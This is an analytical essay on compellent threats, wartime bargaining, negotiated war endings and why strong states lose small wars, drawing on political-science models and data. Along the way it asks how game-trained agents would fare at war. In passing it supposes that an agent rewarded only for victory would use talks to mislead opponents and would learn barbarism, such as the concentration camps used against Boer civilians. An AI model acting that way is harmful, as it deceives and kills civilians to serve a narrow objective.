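Political scientists distinguish deterrent threats, meant to keep an adversary from doing something, from compellent threats, meant to make it change something. Assurances are easier to believe when the threat is deterrent, because the coercer shows its restraint by continuing to do nothing. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) compiles 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. It excludes threats between states already at war.

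| Threats | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41.4% |
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other pairs | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilized troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 12.5% |

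Sechser counts compliance with a threat separately from what the challenger later took by force. In 1990 Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait, and an American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out. This counts as a failed threat, though an agent scored on victories would be credited with a win. The United States would surely have preferred Iraq to leave without a war.

The last two rows fit the theory of costly signals. They are simple comparisons, however, and a government that never moved its troops may not have cared much about its demand. The data offer less support for the theory of tied hands. Many theorists expected democracies to make more believable threats because voters can punish a leader who backs down, but democracies' threats succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for other governments.

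Surprisingly, stronger challengers did worse, and other research also finds a poor record for powerful states. Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of a 2025 book by Reid Pauly, puts the success rate of strong states at about a third. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds 30% of the time. *Standoffs*, which analyses more than 200 compellent threats, finds that nuclear states succeed no more often than others, even when they have the larger arsenal.

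One explanation, from Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, is that powerful states ask for more. In the earlier example, A had to make one demand without knowing B's costs. With its own cost of fighting at 0.10, A did best by asking for 0.65 and accepting a 25% risk of war. If A were strong enough to cut that cost to 0.02, it would do best by asking for 0.69, and the risk of war would rise to 45%. A would be better off on average even though its threats failed more often, so a low success rate is not always a sign of bad strategy.

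Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, gives a different reason. A target that gives in may acquire a reputation for doing so, which invites more demands. The challenger could compensate by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong challengers tend to underestimate how much the target values its reputation.

Both of Sechser's explanations may apply to Stalin's demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin conceded little because he believed the Finns would not dare to stand up to Soviet power. At one point his negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" Finland refused his demands, lost the war that followed, and had to cede more land than he had first demanded. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. The Soviet Union did better by the measure of victory or territory than if Finland had complied, but Stalin had wanted to avoid the war.

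Cebul and colleagues put more weight on doubtful assurances. They argue that the target refuses because it expects further demands even if it gives in. Pauly's version is the "assurance dilemma", in which what a coercer does to make its threats credible also makes its assurances harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues tested their idea in 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands held by Japan. Versions of the story differed in whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had made further demands.

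When China was stronger, participants found its threats more credible and its assurances less so. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Participants were also more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The experiment shows that people can reason this way, but the participants were ordinary citizens reading about a crisis, and a government in a crisis may reason differently. The experiment also does not settle how much of the pattern in Sechser's data comes from doubtful assurances and how much from larger demands or concern for reputation.

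### Taking ground without a threat

States that want land often seize it without first making a threat. In a fait accompli, a state takes something quickly and leaves the other side to decide whether to fight to get it back. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a state handed over territory in response to a public threat. The usual way of gaining territory therefore looks more like brute force than like the bargaining over demands that most theories describe. An objective based on taking ground fits this evidence better than Schelling's account might suggest.

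But a state that takes land in a fait accompli also has to keep it, so the other side's decision whether to fight matters again. Sechser leaves such seizures out of his data because he regards the demand that follows as deterrence, since the state that lost the land complies by doing nothing. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet, each warning the other to drop its claim.

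In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) model such moves as commitments from which the mover cannot retreat. Each of two players can accept the existing division of territory or move in to claim a larger share. If only one moves, the other can concede or fight. If both move, they fight, because neither can back down. Baliga and Sjöström see this pattern in the 1962 war between China and India, whose forces had been pushing into the same remote mountains since the late 1950s. A player who moves does best by claiming the largest share that the other will concede without fighting.

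An agent rewarded for the ground it holds could learn to do this if its simulated opponent were able to concede, since taking more would start a fight in which it might lose everything. If the opponent always fought, the agent would not learn how much it could take without a war. Even with an opponent that can concede, the agent's reward would leave out its own losses in the fight. Suppose A can seize a share of the prize instead of demanding it, with the same odds and losses as in the earlier example, where A had to guess how much B would lose by fighting. Counting its own losses, A should take 0.65 and accept a 25% risk of war. An agent rewarded only for ground would take 0.70 and accept a 50% risk.

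Altman's count also covers only things that an army can seize. Ninety-nine of Sechser's 210 cases included a demand for a policy change, such as lower tariffs or the admission of weapons inspectors, and 23 included a demand to change a leader or a government. An army can sometimes remove a leader by force, but it cannot seize a tariff cut, because the other government has to decide to make it.

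## How fighting leads to a settlement

Fearon's lottery treats a war as a single event that one side wins outright. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objected that nearly all wars end because the states agree to stop while they could still fight. A theory of war therefore has to explain why states must fight before they can agree. In models by Wagner and others, the two sides keep bargaining after the fighting starts. In most of these models, each battle is evidence about who would win if the war were fought to the end.

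### One battle and two demands

Suppose A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, and A doesn't know how strong B is. If they fought until one side could fight no longer, A would have a 0.80 chance of winning against a weak B and a 0.40 chance against a strong one, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.10. As with the earlier bargaining range, a weak B would then concede up to 0.90 of the prize and a strong B up to 0.50. A initially believes there is a 40% chance that B is strong.

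A makes a demand. If B refuses, they fight one battle, which costs each of them 0.02. A loses this battle 70% of the time against a strong B and 30% of the time against a weak one. A then makes a second demand, and if B refuses again, they fight to the end. (In a real war the battle would also change the odds of the later fighting. Here it changes only what A believes.)

A opens by demanding 0.80. A strong B always refuses, since it can get more by fighting. Suppose a weak B bluffs half the time by refusing too. In 100 such disputes, all 40 strong Bs and 30 of the 60 weak ones would refuse. A refusal therefore raises the chance that B is strong from 40% to 40/70, or about 57%.

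They fight, and A loses. This would happen in 28 of the 40 disputes with a strong B and in 9 of the 30 with a weak one, so the chance that B is strong is now 28/37, or about 76%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(strong | A loses) = P(strong) × P(A loses | strong) / [P(strong) × P(A loses | strong) + P(weak) × P(A loses | weak)]

= 0.57 × 0.70 / (0.57 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.30) ≈ 0.76

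For its second demand, A can ask for 0.50, which either kind of B will accept, or for 0.90, which only a weak B will accept. A strong B would fight to the end, which is worth 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 to A. If q is the chance that B is strong, demanding 0.90 is worth

0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.90 − 0.60q

This is less than 0.50 when q is above two thirds. When q is 76%, A demands 0.50, B accepts, and the war ends after one battle. If A had won the battle, q would have fallen to 36%, and A would have demanded 0.90.

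| How the dispute ends | Chance | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A weak B accepts the first demand | 30% | 0.80 |
| A loses the battle and lowers its demand | 37% | 0.50 |
| A wins the battle and a weak B gives in | 21% | 0.90 |
| A wins the battle, a strong B refuses, and they fight to the end | 12% | all or nothing |

The weak B's bluff is also rational, because refusing the first demand gives it the same average payoff as accepting. If it refuses, it has a 30% chance of winning the battle and keeping 0.50, and a 70% chance of losing and keeping 0.10. That averages 0.20 after the cost of the battle.

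A could have avoided all fighting by opening with a demand of 0.52, which even a strong B would accept rather than fight a battle. But A gets about 0.64 on average by opening with a higher demand, so it has good reason to risk a battle. When A settles after losing the battle, it still thinks it would have about an even chance of winning a war fought to the end.

### What battles and offers reveal

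*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) presents a fuller model of this kind. The two sides fight over a series of military objectives, one battle at a time, and a side that takes them all can impose its terms. Between battles they take turns making offers. One side doesn't know whether its enemy is weak, moderately strong or very strong.

If both sides care enough about the future, a weak enemy accepts the first offer. A moderately strong one refuses, fights a battle and then proposes terms that the other side accepts. A very strong one also refuses and fights, but then makes a demand it knows the other side will reject, fights a second battle and gets better terms. The war ends after two battles at most, but takes longer if there are more than three possible levels of strength.

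Slantchev concludes that fighting loses its use once it stops providing information. A war can end once the two sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if both still have a fair chance of victory. A side can also start a war without expecting to win. In the example, a weak B would lose a war fought to the end four times in five. Yet it averages 0.20 by refusing the first demand, while A would leave it no more than about 0.10 if A knew it was weak, and B's 20% chance of winning doesn't measure this gain.

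Battles and offers give different evidence about an enemy's strength. A weak army can win a battle by luck, but it can't keep winning by pretending to be strong. An offer or a refusal can be a bluff, but if every weak enemy would have accepted an offer, a refusal rules out a weak enemy completely, which no single battle can do. The terms of a settlement depend on the military position when the sides agree, which explains why armies often fight for a last advantage just before an armistice.

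Other models simplify the war in different ways. In Powell's 2004 model, only the less informed side makes offers, and it makes them more generous as refusals add up. After each refusal, fighting has a fixed chance of making one of the states collapse. In a 2002 model by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, each battle uses up limited resources and so changes the balance of strength, but they solved the model only for wars of at most two battles. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), they describe their earlier settings as simple.

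None of these models easily explains long wars. If the sides can make offers often, they should learn quickly and settle, as buyers and sellers do in similar models of haggling. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, find that wars can still last quite a long time when the hidden information is about military capability. In their model, the chance that an ongoing war will end in a settlement falls at first and later rises.

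### Fighting when nothing is hidden

States that know everything about each other may also fight. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) proves this for a model in which fighting does only harm, the two sides can always make peace, and neither side's strength is about to change.

Suppose two states share an income of 1 a year equally, and neither receives anything while they fight. Each can hurt the other enough to hold it to a bad settlement of 0.2 a year. Both expect to return to equal shares after two years of fighting, but each expects to get the bad settlement if it gives in earlier. Over ten years, fighting and then settling brings each state 8 × 0.5 = 4, while giving in at once brings 10 × 0.2 = 2. Each therefore fights, although each would have received 5 if they had kept the peace.

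The result depends on these expectations. The model also has outcomes in which the states never fight, and it doesn't determine which expectations they will hold. Slantchev suggests that a state may fear its enemy will take an early offer as a sign of weakness and demand more. He accepts that a model with so many possible outcomes is hard to test. The model shows that such wars are possible, but not that they are common.

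The model treats bearing harm and inflicting it as separate abilities, rather than combining them into a single cost of war. How much a state may have to concede depends on the first, while how much it can demand depends on how much harm it can do in return and what it suffers in doing so. Slantchev uses this distinction to explain why France held Verdun in 1916 despite about 400,000 casualties but gave up in 1940 after about 90,000 deaths. By then the German attack had wrecked the French high command's ability to organise a defence, so France could no longer do enough damage to get better terms.

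A 1967 American report concluded that North Vietnam was holding its losses to a level it could sustain indefinitely, while tempting the United States to send more troops until the American public turned against the war. This strategy didn't require destroying the American army, so an agent that valued North Vietnam's position by its chance of doing that would have rated the position far too low.

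### How a game ends

Go and StarCraft have nothing like A's second demand, so a game-playing agent can't ask for less and stop after a setback like A's lost battle. Its estimated chance of winning falls, and it looks for an action that will raise that chance again.

It can resign, as AlphaZero did when its position was nearly hopeless, but resigning counts as a defeat like any other. In the example, resigning after the lost battle would give B the whole prize, even though B would have accepted half.

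Even a badly beaten state can usually get something in return for giving up. In 1940 the French government could still have fled to Algiers and continued the war from there, which Hitler wanted to avoid. Slantchev argues that this remaining ability to cause trouble won France a German promise not to use the French fleet in the war. Chess players can also settle, by agreeing to a draw, but they can't negotiate its terms.

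Peace terms can divide a dispute in ways that a result of +1, 0 or −1 cannot represent. In the talks that ended the Russo-Japanese War in 1905, Japan gave up its demand for an indemnity but got southern Manchuria, Korea and half of Sakhalin. An agent would need to be able to make and judge such partial concessions, and its opponent would need to be able to accept or refuse them so that the agent could learn from the replies.

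These games also lack ceasefires. Pausing a chess game leaves the position unchanged, but a month's pause in a war can change who would win, because one army may bring up reserves faster than the other.

The games also have no peace that could later break down, because each episode ends with the final score and the next starts from a fresh board. In war, a settlement is worth much less if the enemy attacks again in a year. Slantchev's model of wartime negotiation leaves out this risk too, since it assumes both sides will keep their agreement.

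### How wars between states have ended

The political scientist Eric Min reports that two-thirds of interstate wars in the past two centuries ended through a negotiated agreement. For his book *Words of War* (2025), he used more than 350 sources to record, day by day, when the two sides were fighting and when they were talking in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. He counted talks only if official representatives exchanged or considered offers to end the war, whether or not they meant to settle.

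| Who sought the talks | Rounds of talks | Typical (median) length | Share that ended the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warring states | 113 | 8 days | 34% |
| Outsiders | 76 | 9.5 days | 14% |
| All | 189 | 9 days | 26% |

The 49 successful rounds equal just over half the number of wars. This share is lower than two-thirds because it counts only talks that led directly to the end of the fighting. Some of these rounds confirmed a victory. Min counts, for example, the talks in which Argentina's defeated garrison on the Falkland Islands surrendered to Britain in 1982. A negotiated ending is therefore weaker evidence of compromise than it may seem, although even a surrender requires the loser's consent.

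The states held talks on only 17% of the days in Min's data. This fits poorly with models in which they exchange offers between each battle and the next. One explanation, from the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, is that leaders avoid talks when they think the enemy will take their interest as a sign of weakness. In the Korean War, the two sides fought for a year before formal talks began in July 1951, and for two more years while the talks stopped and started. For much of those two years, they disagreed about how to return prisoners of war.

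Battles seem to affect whether talks are serious. Min finds that talks are more likely to be sincere attempts at peace when recent battles have clearly favoured one side, which fits the learning models. He measures the course of a war by its battles. Alex Weisiger, one of the few others to have compared fighting within wars statistically, uses casualties instead. Casualty figures can be very uncertain, with estimates for the battle of Tuyutí in the Paraguayan War running from 7,000 to 16,000.

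### Talks that help one side fight

Some governments negotiate to improve their military position. In 1982, British forces crossed the Atlantic while the American secretary of state carried proposals between Britain and Argentina. The first two rounds of talks took up more than half of the war and failed, and the British then quickly defeated the Argentinian troops on the Falkland Islands. In 1849, France negotiated with the new Roman Republic, then attacked and destroyed it.

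Min tested whether such cases are part of a wider pattern. He compared days with and without talks in the same war, allowing for ceasefires and for whether fighting was already dying down. There were 30% fewer battles during talks. The drop was 43% when the warring states had sought the talks themselves and 6% when outsiders had pressed them to talk.

Min then compared the fighting in the sixty days before and after each of the roughly 140 rounds of talks that failed to end a war. On average, it shifted in favour of the side that had been attacked at the start of the war. Min argues that attackers begin better prepared and that talks give defenders time to mobilize. The shift was largest after the first failed round, when the defender presumably had the most catching up to do. It did not appear when he repeated the comparison around random dates in the same wars.

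That check makes it unlikely that the passage of time alone explains the defender's recovery, but it doesn't prove that the talks caused it. A government that knows its reinforcements are a month away has a good reason to start talks now, and the reinforcements might have turned the war even without talks.

Min's findings suggest that adding offers and ceasefires to a simulator would not be enough to produce an agent that seeks peace. An agent rewarded only for victory might learn to negotiate, but it would use talks to gain time or mislead its opponent. The opponent could therefore infer little from a ceasefire proposal about whether the agent was willing to settle.

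### Wars fought to decisive defeat

Learning from battles can end a war only if both sides can rely on the settlement. *The Armed Peace*, by Slantchev and Leventoğlu, starts from the idea that ending a war must involve resolving whatever caused it. If the cause was a commitment problem, meaning that one side could not trust the other to keep a deal, better information about strength may not help, and may even confirm that no promise can be relied on.

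Distrust can change A's best choice in the earlier example. A could accept 0.55 of the prize, fight the limited campaign (a 60% chance of winning at a cost of 0.10) or fight the full one (75% at a cost of 0.40). Suppose that only victory in the full campaign would destroy B's ability to fight again. After a settlement or the limited campaign, B returns with probability r and takes whatever A has gained.

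| A's choice | Value to A | If r = 0 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 0.55 | 0.55 × (1 − r) | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Limited campaign | 0.60 × (1 − r) − 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Full campaign | 0.75 − 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If r is above about 36%, the full campaign is A's best choice. B could offer more, but above 65%, even a promise of the whole prize is worth less to A than the full campaign. The plan most likely to bring victory then also has the highest payoff, so an agent trained to win would choose correctly.

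Bargaining theory thus predicts that some wars will go on until one side is decisively defeated. The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *How Wars End* that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Second World War because Hitler had broken so many agreements that a deal leaving him in power with his army intact would have been worth very little. Distrust between the Allies also mattered, and Slantchev mentions the fear that accepting anything less from Germany might split their uneasy alliance with the Soviet Union.

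Such an enemy can be hard to identify. *Slow to Learn*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, studies a state that is unsure how far its enemy wants to conquer it. Unlike in the usual learning models, bargaining while fighting then doesn't fully reveal which kind of enemy the state faces. An agent's win probability doesn't help it judge this. In the table, A has a 75% chance of winning the full campaign both when r is 0, where the campaign is a mistake, and when r is 0.5, where it is the best choice.

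Even in a war for unconditional surrender, victory can depend on the loser's decision. In the summer of 1945 Japan had more than two million men under arms in its home islands. Its army leaders did not expect to defeat an American invasion, but they hoped to kill enough of the invaders to get better terms. Slantchev argues that they lost this hope mainly because the Soviet Union declared war on 9 August and quickly overwhelmed the Japanese army in Manchuria. He gives less weight to the atomic bombs, though historians still disagree about this.

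Japan surrendered before the Allies had invaded its main islands. The surrender was officially unconditional, but the Allied declaration demanding it had not mentioned the emperor's fate, and many have taken this omission as a sign that he could stay. Credible estimates of American casualties in an invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost main island, ranged from 63,000 to 100,000. An agent rewarded only for victory, and certain of winning either way, would have had no reason to prefer the surrender to the invasion.

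## Limited aims and adversaries who want different things

The Allies fought on in the Second World War until Germany and Japan surrendered, but states often go to war for limited aims, meaning aims short of destroying the adversary or its power to resist. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz distinguished wars to overthrow an enemy from wars for an advantage at the peace table. A state that has overthrown its enemy can dictate terms, but one that has achieved a limited aim, such as occupying a border district, still has an enemy to negotiate with. It can keep the district or trade it for something else.

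*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) gives Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel as an example of a limited-aims strategy. Egyptian forces crossed the Suez Canal and took a strip of the Sinai desert, which Israel had held since 1967. By the time the fighting stopped, Israeli forces had crossed the canal the other way and cut off one of Egypt's two armies there. A score based on the fighting would probably have given Israel the win. But the war led to new negotiations, and a treaty had returned almost all of the Sinai to Egypt by 1982.

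Clausewitz also argued that the value of the object should decide how much a state sacrifices for it and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the state should give up the object and make peace. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) draws on Clausewitz's idea that war comes close to its pure form, with a whole country mobilized, only when a "grand and powerful purpose" is at stake. An agent rewarded only for winning keeps trying to win as long as it has any chance, whatever the sacrifice.

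### Capability, resolve and goals

Two sides in a war can differ in capability (what they have to fight with), in resolve, and in goals. These differences are easy to confuse because a strong state fighting a weak one often differs from it in all three.

They can also occur separately. Suppose two countries with equal navies both want the same island, but only one needs it to protect its shipping. Their capabilities and goals are the same, but the country that needs the island will probably accept higher losses to get it. Now suppose the other country doesn't want the island at all and is fighting to show an ally that it keeps its promises. It may be content to lose the island after a respectable fight.

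Adversaries with different goals can still be strictly opposed. In the arcade game Ms Pac-Man, which Goodman and colleagues use as an example of asymmetry, one agent can play Pac-Man and another all the ghosts. Their moves and objectives differ, but whatever helps the ghosts hurts Pac-Man. In a war, the two sides' goals may be compatible. An occupying power might mainly want to keep its rival's bases out of a country, while the insurgents want the occupying army to leave. Both could be satisfied if the country became independent and neutral.

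### Winning nine engagements in ten

Suppose a strong state is fighting insurgents and wins nine engagements in ten. It values its aim at 0.5, and its losses from each year of fighting are 0.08 on the same scale. After 0.5/0.08 = 6.25 years, its losses equal the value of the aim. If the insurgents can last seven years, and the state follows Clausewitz's rule of giving up an aim once the losses exceed its value, the insurgents prevail.

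The state could win more engagements by sending more troops, or save money by sending fewer:

| Force | Engagements won | Cost per year | Years until costs reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 0.05 | 10 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.08 | 6.25 |
| Large | 95% | 0.10 | 5 |

An agent scored on engagements would choose the large force, which has to leave before the insurgents give up. The small force can outlast them, losing 7 × 0.05 = 0.35 and gaining 0.5, for a net gain of 0.15. This assumes that the insurgents last seven years against either force, as they might if they can hide and choose when to fight. The large force would be the better choice if it could wear them out in less than three and a half years.

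One weakness of Clausewitz's rule is that it counts losses the state can no longer recover. If the state knew after 6.25 years that the insurgents would give up in another nine months, it should stay, since it would lose only 0.06 more to gain something worth 0.5. But it can't know this, and a state that looks only at future losses may leave at about the same time.

For example, the state with the medium force might start out 90% sure that the insurgents are fragile, with a 30% chance of collapsing in any year. It sees a 10% chance that they will never collapse. Another year of war is worth fighting only if the chance of a collapse that year is above 0.08/0.5 = 16%. At first that chance is 27%. After five years without a collapse, the state is only 60% sure that the insurgents are fragile, and the chance of a collapse the next year is 18%. After six years the chance is about 15%, so the state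 leaves. Both kinds of insurgents lose nine engagements in ten, so the state can't tell from its victories which kind it is fighting.

### Opponents in self-play

Designers can represent unequal capabilities in self-play by giving one side more units and having an agent learn each side. Goodman and colleagues warn that this is harder than it sounds, because what an agent learns as Blue may not predict how a very different Red will behave. The agent therefore can't simply play against a copy of itself, but designers can deal with this problem through extra work, without changing the objective.

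Resolve and goals are harder to represent, because self-play usually makes the opponent's reward the negative of the agent's own. If the state in the example loses 0.08 for each year of fighting, insurgents trained this way gain 0.08. They would rather see the state withdraw after six years than today. They would even gain 0.06 overall by fighting for seven years and then giving up, since the state would have lost 0.56 to achieve an aim worth 0.5.

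Real insurgents also suffer from the war. Suppose they value independence at 3 and lose 0.2 for each year of fighting. If the state withdraws after six years, they end up with 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 and the state with −0.48. If it withdraws at once, they get 3 and the state gets 0, so both are better off. A model in which each side's reward is the negative of the other's cannot represent this shared interest in a shorter war.

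AlphaStar's developers trained it against a wide range of opponents, which they called a league. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the league had twelve agents in training. Three were main agents, one for each type of army in StarCraft. Three "exploiters" were trained to beat the main agents, and six others were trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. The developers regularly saved copies of the agents and added them as further opponents. Goodman and colleagues take this elaborate set-up as a sign of how hard it is to stop an agent from adapting too closely to one style of play.

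The league changes how AlphaStar's opponents fight but not their objective, which is to win the game. An exploiter may learn an odd surprise attack that works only against one main agent, or hit-and-run raids if they help destroy the enemy's base. It cannot win by making the game so long and damaging that AlphaStar would do better to quit, because a longer game does not reduce AlphaStar's reward.

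The league's method of choosing opponents could make matters worse. If each engagement counted as a game, the insurgents would look like an easy opponent, and AlphaStar played fewer league games against easy opponents.

Goals may also change during a war, for instance when setbacks on another front force a commander to give up an attack and send reinforcements there. Goodman and colleagues found that none of the games they compared with wargames really included such changes. They expected that applying what an agent had learned under one objective to another would remain difficult for some time, unless the agent had trained on both. They thought programs that search ahead with a simulator should adjust better.

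### Why strong states lose

Mack studied wars that industrial powers had lost to much weaker opponents since 1945. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of only 15,000. After 1946 it built up a force of nearly 200,000 and still had to withdraw. Its defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 involved only 3% of its troops in Indochina. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' organisation in Algiers, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still gave up the war within four years. The army's use of torture in Algiers had helped turn people in France against the war.

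Mack explains these defeats by differences in resolve. The Algerians could not invade France, so the war was limited for France and total for them. Fighting takes priority over everything else in a total war, but in a limited war it competes with welfare programs and lower taxes, and the quarrels over it become a burden in themselves. The insurgents therefore benefit if they can provoke the strong state into sending more troops, as in the table. Even at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, less than a quarter of one per cent of Americans were serving there. Mack concludes that politics held the United States back, since it had plenty of people and money left.

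Mack ran no statistical test, partly because he thought there were too few such wars. This left him considerable room to explain exceptions. He attributed the Soviet Union's success in crushing resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 largely to its strong security interest in both countries. That may be right, but resolve can explain almost any result if one judges it after the war. Mack doubted that any single model could account for every case.

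Arreguín-Toft thinks strategy is a better predictor. A strong state can attack directly by trying to destroy or capture the enemy's forces, or it can use what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly against civilians. A weak side can defend directly or fight as guerrillas. He classes direct attack and defence as direct approaches because they target the enemy's ability to fight, and barbarism and guerrilla war as indirect because they mainly target its will. If both sides use the same approach, the strong side should benefit fully from its advantage. If their approaches differ, the weak side can avoid the enemy's strength and prolong the war.

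He tested this on about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998. To measure strength, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the strong side's figure because strong states have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the strong side's halved figure was still at least five times the weak side's.

| | Same approach | Different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong side won | 76% | 37% |
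| Weak side won | 24% | 63% |
| Average length | 2.69 years | 4.86 years |

The difference is large and unlikely to be chance, but his other figures imply that the two sides used different approaches in only about 22 of these wars. About 35 of the weak side's roughly 50 victories came in wars where both sides used the same approach, which the theory predicts the strong side will win. Predicting that the stronger side always wins would have been right in about 71% of the wars, and following the theory would have been right in about 74%. The theory does better when he splits wars in which strategies changed into separate parts, because the weak side then won 78% of the contests between different approaches.

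His coding may also favour the theory. He counts a bombing campaign as barbarism if, among other things, it went on killing civilians after there was considerable doubt that it was working, so a campaign that was clearly working would not count. This makes it less surprising that bombing coded as barbarism tends to fail against a direct defence.

The theory also predicts that barbarism works against guerrillas. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Boer commanders chose guerrilla war partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the soldiers killed on both sides combined. Britain won the war. If Arreguín-Toft is right, an agent rewarded only for victory would have reason to learn this method, and its reward would include no penalty for using it.

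The political scientist Patricia Sullivan looks instead at what the strong state is trying to achieve. The University of Georgia's *power play* reports that she analysed all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker adversary. She placed the strong states' aims on a scale from those that brute force can achieve to those that need the target to comply. Driving an army out of a neighbouring country is near the brute-force end, and getting a government to change its policy is near the other.

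Sullivan's model, which also accounted for the type of opponent and for allies, was right in 80% of the conflicts. It gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the Gulf War of 1991. Both wars had already ended, so these figures show how well the model fits past wars more than how well it would forecast new ones. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises her related work, which found that interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average and 75% succeeded, while those that needed compliance lasted 36 months and fewer than half achieved their main political aim.

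With the example's values, 15 months of war with a 75% chance of success is worth 0.75 × 0.5 − 1.25 × 0.08 = 0.275 to the strong state. Three years with a 50% chance is worth 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, or almost nothing. Sullivan argues that strong states are more likely to enter such wars when they are unsure how much success will require.

The three explanations partly fit together. Mack's account can explain why the strong state values its aim at only 0.5, Arreguín-Toft's can explain why the insurgents can last seven years, and Sullivan's can explain why winning nine engagements in ten doesn't end the war sooner. They differ on what the state would have to change to win. On Mack's account, the same army and strategy could win if the country cared more. Arreguín-Toft replies that strong states often care a great deal. Britain fought the Boers because it believed the sea route to India, and so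 its empire, depended on southern Africa. He adds that resolve alone doesn't explain why some of these wars end quickly. Sullivan accepts that resolve and strategy both matter but argues that neither guarantees compliance.

### The American war in Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft tested Mack's argument on Vietnam because the war looked like the best case for it. By his measure, the American side was about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. Yet the United States withdrew its troops in 1973 without securing a viable, noncommunist South Vietnam.

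The Tet offensive of 1968 is Mack's best evidence. The US Army measured success by the number of enemy dead, and by that measure Tet was a dramatic defeat for the communist forces. But the offensive shocked the American public. President Johnson decided not to run again, and the government refused a request for more troops for the first time, turning down about 200,000. An agent trained on the body count would have learned that Tet was a success for the United States.

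But Americans did care about the war. They stayed for almost five years after Tet, and about 58,000 of them died in the whole war. Arreguín-Toft argues that American leaders thought their standing as head of the "free world" was at stake, and that their resolve grew once they were involved.

He divides the war into four contests. American troops won the large battles against regular units so consistently that North Vietnam's leaders studied the results and moved more of their resources into guerrilla war. In the guerrilla war, American search-and-destroy missions relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many civilians, and the balance slowly shifted towards the guerrillas. The bombing of the North also failed, as his theory predicts for barbarism against a direct defence. The fourth contest was barbarism against guerrillas, which his theory predicts will succeed.

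This account explains better than Mack's why an army could keep winning battles without making progress. But Arreguín-Toft has to classify the whole war one way, and he chose "different approaches" because he judged that the direct attacks on guerrillas had decided it. Someone who gave more weight to the large battles would have classified it the other way, and Vietnam would then count against the theory. North Vietnam also finished the war with a conventional army that included tanks, not with guerrillas. It took Saigon in 1975, after the Americans had left, and their decision not to return is easier to explain by resolve.

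Sullivan's distinction fits the bombing especially well. The United States wanted the North's government to stop supporting the war in the South, which only that government could decide to do. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1966 that the United States did not want to destroy or overthrow it. According to Arreguín-Toft, the North's leaders feared and hated the bombing but never considered changing their aims because of it. By 1967 McNamara had concluded that forcing them to give in, if possible at all, would have meant something close to genocide.

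Each explanation accounts for part of the war, so Vietnam alone cannot show which is right in general. But it suggests that a better record in battle would not have been enough. The United States could have chosen an aim that depended less on compliance, such as conquering the North, but that would have risked war with China, which had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

### Victory over a nuclear-armed enemy

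A state with nuclear weapons can respond to defeat by using them. In February 2026 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear weapons research, held a workshop on how to win against such states. Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussion in *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries*. They define a theory of victory as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy, and want it to cover how the war ends as well as how to fight it.

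The participants played a wargame in which Russia enters a Baltic state, starts to lose and uses four nuclear weapons against NATO. North Korea uses biological weapons and then sets off a nuclear explosion as a warning. By the end of the game, China has invaded Taiwan. Several participants thought the United States might sometimes have to hold back militarily to keep an enemy from using nuclear weapons to avoid a disastrous defeat. Many agreed that the best realistic outcome was "not decisive victory" but denying the enemy any gain from nuclear threats while accepting uncomfortable compromises.

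A small calculation shows why holding back can be right even for a state that is winning. Let complete victory be worth 1, a settlement that leaves the enemy government in power 0.6, and a nuclear war −20. If n is the chance that pressing on leads to nuclear war, and it otherwise brings complete victory, pressing on is worth

(1 − n) × 1 − 20n = 1 − 21n

This is less than 0.6 when n is above about 1.9%. At n = 5%, pressing on is worth −0.05, but an agent that maximizes its chance of winning would continue because it has a 95% chance of victory.

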